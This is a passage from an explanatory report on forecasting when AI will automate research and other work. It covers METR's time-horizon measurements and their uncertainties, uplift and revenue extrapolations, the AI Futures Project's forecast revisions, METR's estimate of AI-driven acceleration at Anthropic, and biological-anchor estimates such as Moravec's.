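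*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons into time. If the best model can do a task half the time, then at the pace of early 2025, horizons would double twice in about 14 months, and the best model at that point could do the task 80% of the time. For GPT-5, whose two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, the wait would be closer to 17 months.

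Kwa and colleagues estimated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They randomly drew new sets of task families, tasks and attempts from the originals, refitted everything, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each model's horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. The slope is less uncertain because the errors are correlated across models. For example, a draw with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon at once.

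In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting date.

| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| First suite | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
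| First suite | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The third column's 196 days differs from the 207 above because it includes models released later in 2025. The fourth row borrows the old results for the three earliest models.)

On either suite, growth is faster when measured from a later starting date, which suggests that progress really did speed up. Epoch AI found the same speed-up in several other measures of AI capability, beginning around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

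The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, since it has no rigid rule for choosing them. A doubling time of "about four months" therefore depends on the choice of starting date and task suite, and changing either could easily move the figure by a month.

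### The 16-hour ceiling

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models usually failed. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the top half of that range was extrapolated beyond anything METR had tested. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

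On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Beyond that limit, forecasters could still say that a model's horizon was long, but they could no longer use the newest points to tell whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

Adding longer tasks makes time horizon estimates less uncertain. On the first suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon, and the extra tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 reduced this to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 estimated to take eight hours or more.

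### The November 2026 update and tasks that need judgment

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It focused on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon of the leading models has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. This is slower than the 89-day doubling time that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024, but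 the tasks have changed too much for the comparison to be evidence of a slowdown. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a working week" is much rougher than the nine minutes METR assigned to a bug fix.

The models did worse where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. In one exercise, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers graded. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements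 don't fit together well, but under either one the best models were at most barely good enough.

How companies train their models probably explains the gap. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately. The merit of a new research direction may not be clear for months, and experts may disagree about it even then.

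METR has too few judgment tasks to calculate a doubling time. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but the size of that step is unknown, as it is for steps between levels of automation. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. This is a serious gap for forecasting automated AI research, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of a researcher's job.

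### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption using 26 AI systems' results on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, requiring only that average difficulty never fall as tasks get longer and that the shape be the same for every system.

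The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a person needs for a task barely predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours. To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves were more accurate than a version of METR's on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

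GPT-4, at three and a half minutes, is in this flat stretch, and the trend since 2023 starts with it. Part of the growth since then was therefore easier than the chart makes it look. However, Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score based on its results across the whole suite, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's trend line therefore seems to track general ability at software tasks quite well, even where the figures in minutes are misleading.

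They also do not affect the exponential trend. Release dates play no part in fitting an AI model's curve, so the method does not bias the points towards a straight line. This does not establish that the line will stay straight. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four models of growth with very different futures fit the existing data about equally well.

The flat stretch matters more now that METR has moved to longer tasks. Difficulty might level off again beyond 30 hours, which would make horizons jump with little change in ability. It might also steepen, and horizons would stall while models kept improving. METR's standard curve can't show either pattern because it assumes a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons.

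In some collections of tasks, length may hardly predict success. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was unrelated to the models' success rate, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. METR's January note mentions this result, but its author says the reason is unknown to them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, sensibly concludes that a horizon is a compact summary of how one model did on one set of tasks, compared with one group of people. The S-shaped curve is a convenient description, but it doesn't explain why models fail.

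### Errors in the human times

The human task times are uncertain, but the standard calculation treats them as exact. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Ordinary uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The largest effect came from assuming that the human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, which would raise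 or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

An error of this kind multiplies every horizon by the same number, so it does not change the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, a forecaster who used the wrong times would date a given horizon only about four months too early or too late.

Errors in the estimated task times matter more if they grow with the length of the task. Suppose METR measures a rise in horizon from one hour to 16 hours over two years, which is four doublings, or one every six months. If the one-hour estimates are accurate but the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, the horizon doubled only three times, or once every eight months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent bias in the guesses could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated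 in 2025. ErnestScribbler notes that the available data can't rule out a similar bias, which would arise if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

Inaccurate estimates of task length may have distorted the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on their own tasks. The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would take. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too short, especially for the easy repairs, which would lower the horizons of weaker models and make growth look too steep.

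METR's March note lists other weak points. The choice of tasks matters most, and accounts for much of the factor-of-two uncertainty in each direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Noise in the task lengths probably also inflates the highest 50% horizons, perhaps by a large fraction, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated by chance. A single group of tasks can also have a surprising influence. When METR removed the tasks whose contents are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because the model had done so well on five machine-learning problems among them.

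Better human data would settle many of these doubts, but each new set of tasks needs its own expensive timing study. As a shortcut, *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating how difficult tasks are from AI models' results and then converting difficulty into human time. The conversion would be unreliable where difficulty and human time are only loosely related, as they are for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

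### Tidy tasks, newcomers and automatic scoring

Critics also object that the tasks behind METR's chart are unlike real work. The tasks come with clear instructions, stand alone and have a definite right answer, whereas office work involves vague requests, changing circumstances and other people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because a computer could score even the messiest task in the suite.

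The people METR times are also new to the task and lack the background knowledge an employee builds up. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. On problems like these, a two-hour horizon would correspond to only about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. METR says readers should think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. That is a fair definition, but it means forecasters can't compare horizons directly with the hours experienced staff record.

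Automatic scoring probably overstates the models' abilities more than either of these. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for anyone to use. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A deeper problem, which METR describes in its January note, is that companies can train their models on any task that a computer can score, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate what the models can do elsewhere. A critic writing in Transformer argues that similar trends on other benchmarks provide little reassurance, since those benchmarks have the same faults and AI companies tune their models for all of them. METR has a partial defence because about 85% of its second suite was private and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. The human-graded exercises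 in the November update are a more direct response.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that holding AI to the same success rate at every task length may understate its progress towards human performance, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's records give this some support. In the first suite, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. However, METR says that many of the failures had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task, so the true human success rate on long tasks is probably higher than the recorded rate.

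Records from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison with real work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate this gap. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes for work at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

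Those ratios are an imperfect test of METR's measurements. METR had not measured the longer horizons directly, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability. The 80% standard is also hard to meet on real requests, because some of them are impossible to fulfil. If a quarter were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length. Even so, impossible requests would have to be common to explain most of a gap of more than thirtyfold, which is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the latest pace.

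## Turning the trend into a date

To get a date from a doubling time, a forecaster must decide whether the trend applies to work other than software, how long a horizon would count as automation, and whether growth will continue at its present pace. Each decision can move the date by a year or more.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) looks for the same trend in other fields by estimating horizons from benchmarks that range from science questions and mathematics contests to computer use and self-driving. The data are less detailed than for METR's own tasks, so any single result is noisy. On the software and reasoning benchmarks, 50% horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tests where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

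A large gap between the software and computer-use horizons can amount to a short delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind software. METR found broadly similar growth across the benchmarks, so assuming equal doubling times is reasonable for the group but less safe for any one field.

The same model can also have very different horizons on different tasks. Epoch AI cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People complete about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet those systems could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Horizons vary widely even within programming. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades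 by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence about ordinary office work. The researchers took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left more than 10,000 that involve at least some text. They wrote two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five models from a pool of more than 40. People with experience of the job then estimated how long the work would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient. OpenAI's GDPval is a similar exercise that covers about a tenth as many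 occupations.

The preliminary results are based on more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people three to four hours, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded about 65% of the time. Success rates varied by field, from 47% for legal work to 73% for the written part of installation, maintenance and repair.

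A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 52%, whereas GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks implies a drop from 60% to 19%. Mertens and colleagues compare METR's pattern to a crashing wave, because a small gain in ability takes a model from usually failing to usually succeeding at tasks of a given length. They compare their own pattern to a rising tide, because success improves on short and long tasks together.

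Because the curve is so flat, horizons are misleading for this kind of work, and an employer would learn more from the yearly gain in success rate. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, about as fast as in software. But on their curve, doubling the length of a task changes the success rate by only about two percentage points. A year of such doublings therefore raises the success rate by about seven points, close to the 8 to 11 points a year they measured directly.

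If that pace continues, models will complete most of these text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, at minimally sufficient quality. Near-perfect reliability or superior quality would take several more years. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario, since growth in computing power and progress in algorithms could both slow. The quality standard also matters a great deal. For a one-hour task, their curves for all the models together give a 63% chance of a minimally sufficient answer and a 28% chance of a superior one.

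The study has its own weaknesses. Raters guessed how long tasks take instead of timing anyone, and random errors in those guesses would make the curve look flatter than it is. They also judged each answer outside the context of the job it belongs to. As Mertens and colleagues say, the success rates don't translate directly into shares of jobs that AI could automate. Still, the results are good evidence that rapid progress extends well beyond programming, and they give reason not to assume that METR's steep curve does too.

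### How long a horizon counts as automation

If the horizon is *h* now and the forecaster chooses a target *H*, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log₂(*H* / *h*).

Suppose the best model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026, and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 645-fold, which is 9.3 doublings. That takes 34 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 65 months at the pace since 2019 of seven months per doubling.

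A newer starting point is the time horizon of one working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. If 40 hours is its 50% horizon, a rough estimate of its 80% horizon is eight hours, because 80% horizons in METR's first task suite were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
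| 3.1 hours at 80%, spring 2026 | Work-month (167 hours) | 5.7 | 21 months | 40 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, spring 2026 | Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 34 months | 65 months |
| 8 hours at 80%, autumn 2026 | Work-month | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |
| 8 hours at 80%, autumn 2026 | Work-year | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |
| 40 hours at 50%, autumn 2026 | Work-month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
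| 40 hours at 50%, autumn 2026 | Work-year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

The dates run from mid-2027 to autumn 2031. The starting figure matters least. At the faster pace, both 80% starting points put the work-year in the first half of 2029. Choosing a work-year over a work-month adds 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff, so counting experienced staff's hours instead of newcomers' would add another two to four doublings.

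Nobody has derived the right target horizon from data. A work-month might be enough for jobs made up of short projects, while a work-year might be too little for a job that depends on years of accumulated knowledge. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Even specialists revise their targets based on impressions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

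### Growth that speeds up

The calculation so far assumes exponential growth, but there is an argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than that. If AI one day outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. So at some point each doubling must start to take less time than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time before it. Then *n* doublings take

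*d* × (1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*) months.

With *d* = 3.6 and *q* = 0.9, the 9.3 doublings to a work-year take 22 months instead of 34, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. With *q* = 0.95, it becomes infinite after 72 months. Yet after four doublings the two versions differ by only about a month, which is far too little to detect in METR's noisy data. A forecaster therefore has to choose *q* largely by judgement, even though the forecast date can depend on that choice.

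The argument also depends on what an infinite horizon means. People, like AI, fail more often at longer tasks, so AI could outperform them on tasks of every length even if its 80% horizon stayed finite.

### The AI Futures Model

Growth could also speed up because AI helps build better AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) combines this feedback with the METR trend. It measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains a model on the same chips with algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute triples.

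The user first chooses the time horizon that an automated coder (AC) would need to replace a company's software engineers. The model extends the METR trend to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires. It then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the help they get from AI. Growth may slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment or energy. The model repeats the simulation many times with different settings and gives a range of dates.

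After AC, the next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research. Besides coding, it needs research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company prepare experiments sooner, but it still has to run them on a limited number of chips, and better taste helps it get more out of each one. Two further milestones are top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is far better than those experts.

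As AI improves, its research taste improves too, so each experiment yields more. But the easy discoveries go first, so each further gain takes more research effort. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no additional chips. If it doesn't, progress slows until companies can add computing power. Simulated times from SAR to superintelligence range from a few months to many years.

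The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, mostly because it included a smaller AI speedup to research before that point. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median date was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and his 90th percentile was 2085.

A physicist who writes as titotal criticised the earlier model for lacking both a strong conceptual justification and validation against existing data. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the forecasters never asked anyone to trust the model completely and used other evidence themselves. That is a fair defence of building a model, but it doesn't answer the complaint about precision. The group says that in the new model, too, data support only some of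 the settings and the rest are intuitive guesses.

A researcher at METR built a simpler model with deliberately cautious assumptions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at their current rates. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The result doesn't require full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, so someone who doubts both can still get a date in the early 2030s.

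### The April and August updates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026.

| Forecast | Main reason for the change | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | New model | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
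| November 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's second task suite and added three newly tested models. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. The growing use of coding agents also influenced them, and they gave a little weight to AI company researchers' continued predictions of early automation.

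By August they were looking for something to use alongside time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that they didn't know what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

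wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

Uplift has a clearer target than time horizon but a much less certain starting point. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027 for AC, while 1.04 gives spring 2030.

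Measuring uplift is also getting harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to join its trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many developers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures the benefit. Staff surveys avoid these problems, but they record beliefs, and employees of an AI company may overrate its products. A constant bias would distort the level of uplift more than its growth. Lifland and colleagues point out that even if staff exaggerate, their answers still imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months, unless the exaggeration has been getting worse.

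Their other new method uses revenue. It extrapolates the relationship between the leading AI developer's revenue and the capability of its models to guess how much a company would be earning when it reached AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company uses to serve customers. Its growth rate is also unstable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, had become a larger share of the total.

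A cruder version ignores capability and extrapolates revenue until it rivals the world economy. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated that annual revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold each year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At 3.2-fold growth, it would take more than a year longer. Every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off long before that point, although none sold something that could in principle do every kind of work.

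Kokotajlo found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates for AC. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs to all three, and a general expectation of fast progress would have affected every choice. His colleagues' distributions were also very wide, with Lifland's 10th percentile at June 2027 and his 90th at October 2070.

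### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. It draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

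METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

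Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's actual speed-up would be smaller than measured.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Progress can accelerate without AI doing the research, as it did in 2024.

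Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. He also points to a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

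The estimate still has some value despite the redactions, because METR was free to share its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed. But METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so a forecaster outside Anthropic should take figures well below 2 seriously.

A forecast can also count the acceleration twice. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months comes from models that companies built while AI was already helping them. Halving it because research now goes twice as fast would count that help again. The estimated research speedup should shorten a forecast mainly by making further acceleration more likely.

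### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers themselves must be working far more than twice as fast. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast.

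She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½.

With experiment compute unchanged, making research two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess for today is therefore about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelvefold.

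The tenfold figure is sensitive to the exponent. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 and compute 0.3, tripling the rate would take less than five times the labour. Cotra stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower. But if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the uplift is well above 2 in any version of the calculation where researchers have to wait for experiments.

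### The November update

METR's estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than anything else that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now expected SAR during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

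They reached these dates by several routes.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

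The last method keeps only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate and takes their median date. It gives the earliest date partly because AI in those histories usually has better research taste already. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later, because fewer of the remaining histories had very rapid growth.

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal records or reports from Anthropic's staff, so an error in one source could make several of the forecasts too early. Filtering can't repair a faulty model, because runs that had less than a 4% chance of matching reality may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong. They call the analysis preliminary and published it quickly because they considered the subject urgent.

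The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow development would forecast later dates.

### The case for bottlenecks

Critics of these forecasts argue that some part of the research will not speed up. METR's Thomas Kwa has examined how work other than coding could limit the benefit of faster coding. If researchers spend half their time coding, and each unit of progress needs a fixed amount of both coding and other work, even instant coding could only double their output. In general, if AI does not speed up a share *s* of the original work, the greatest possible overall speed-up is 1/*s*, so a tenfold speed-up is possible only if that share is a tenth or less.

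Experiments are the most obvious limit, because a company with a million AI researchers could still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Model includes this limit, so additional coding ability matters less and less in its later stages. Lifland replies that a company with a huge supply of AI labour can shift its research towards questions that need more thought and fewer chips. Better research taste would also help by reducing the number of wasted experiments.

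METR's findings give the modellers some support. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. He thinks forecasters should have seen the acceleration coming. Greenblatt, for example, had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

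In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although growth in its training compute didn't speed up. This counts against the view that additional research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that limited computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so companies might be unable to discover them until they can afford bigger training runs.

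Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that progress might or might not keep accelerating afterwards. A forecaster can therefore accept an early date for SAR and still expect a long wait for AI that can do most other work.

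## Estimating the computing power needed from biology

Task lengths, uplift and revenue are useful to forecasters only once AI does enough real work to measure. For decades it did not, so forecasters relied on biological anchors, because the brain was the only working example of general intelligence.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges and motion in its own small patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions a second. The best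 supercomputers of 1998 reached a few per cent of that.

In a paper of the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was very good. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, Nvidia's H100 chip does about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. If one instruction is worth roughly one FLOP, the computing power Moravec estimated for a human brain costs about $4,500.

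Moravec thought that growth in computing power set the pace for intelligent machines, but supercomputers passed his estimate of 10^14 operations a second in the mid-2000s without becoming intelligent. His estimate was of the power needed to run a mind once somebody has the program. Modern developers get the program by training a model, which takes vastly more computation than running it for a second.

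### Cotra's six anchors

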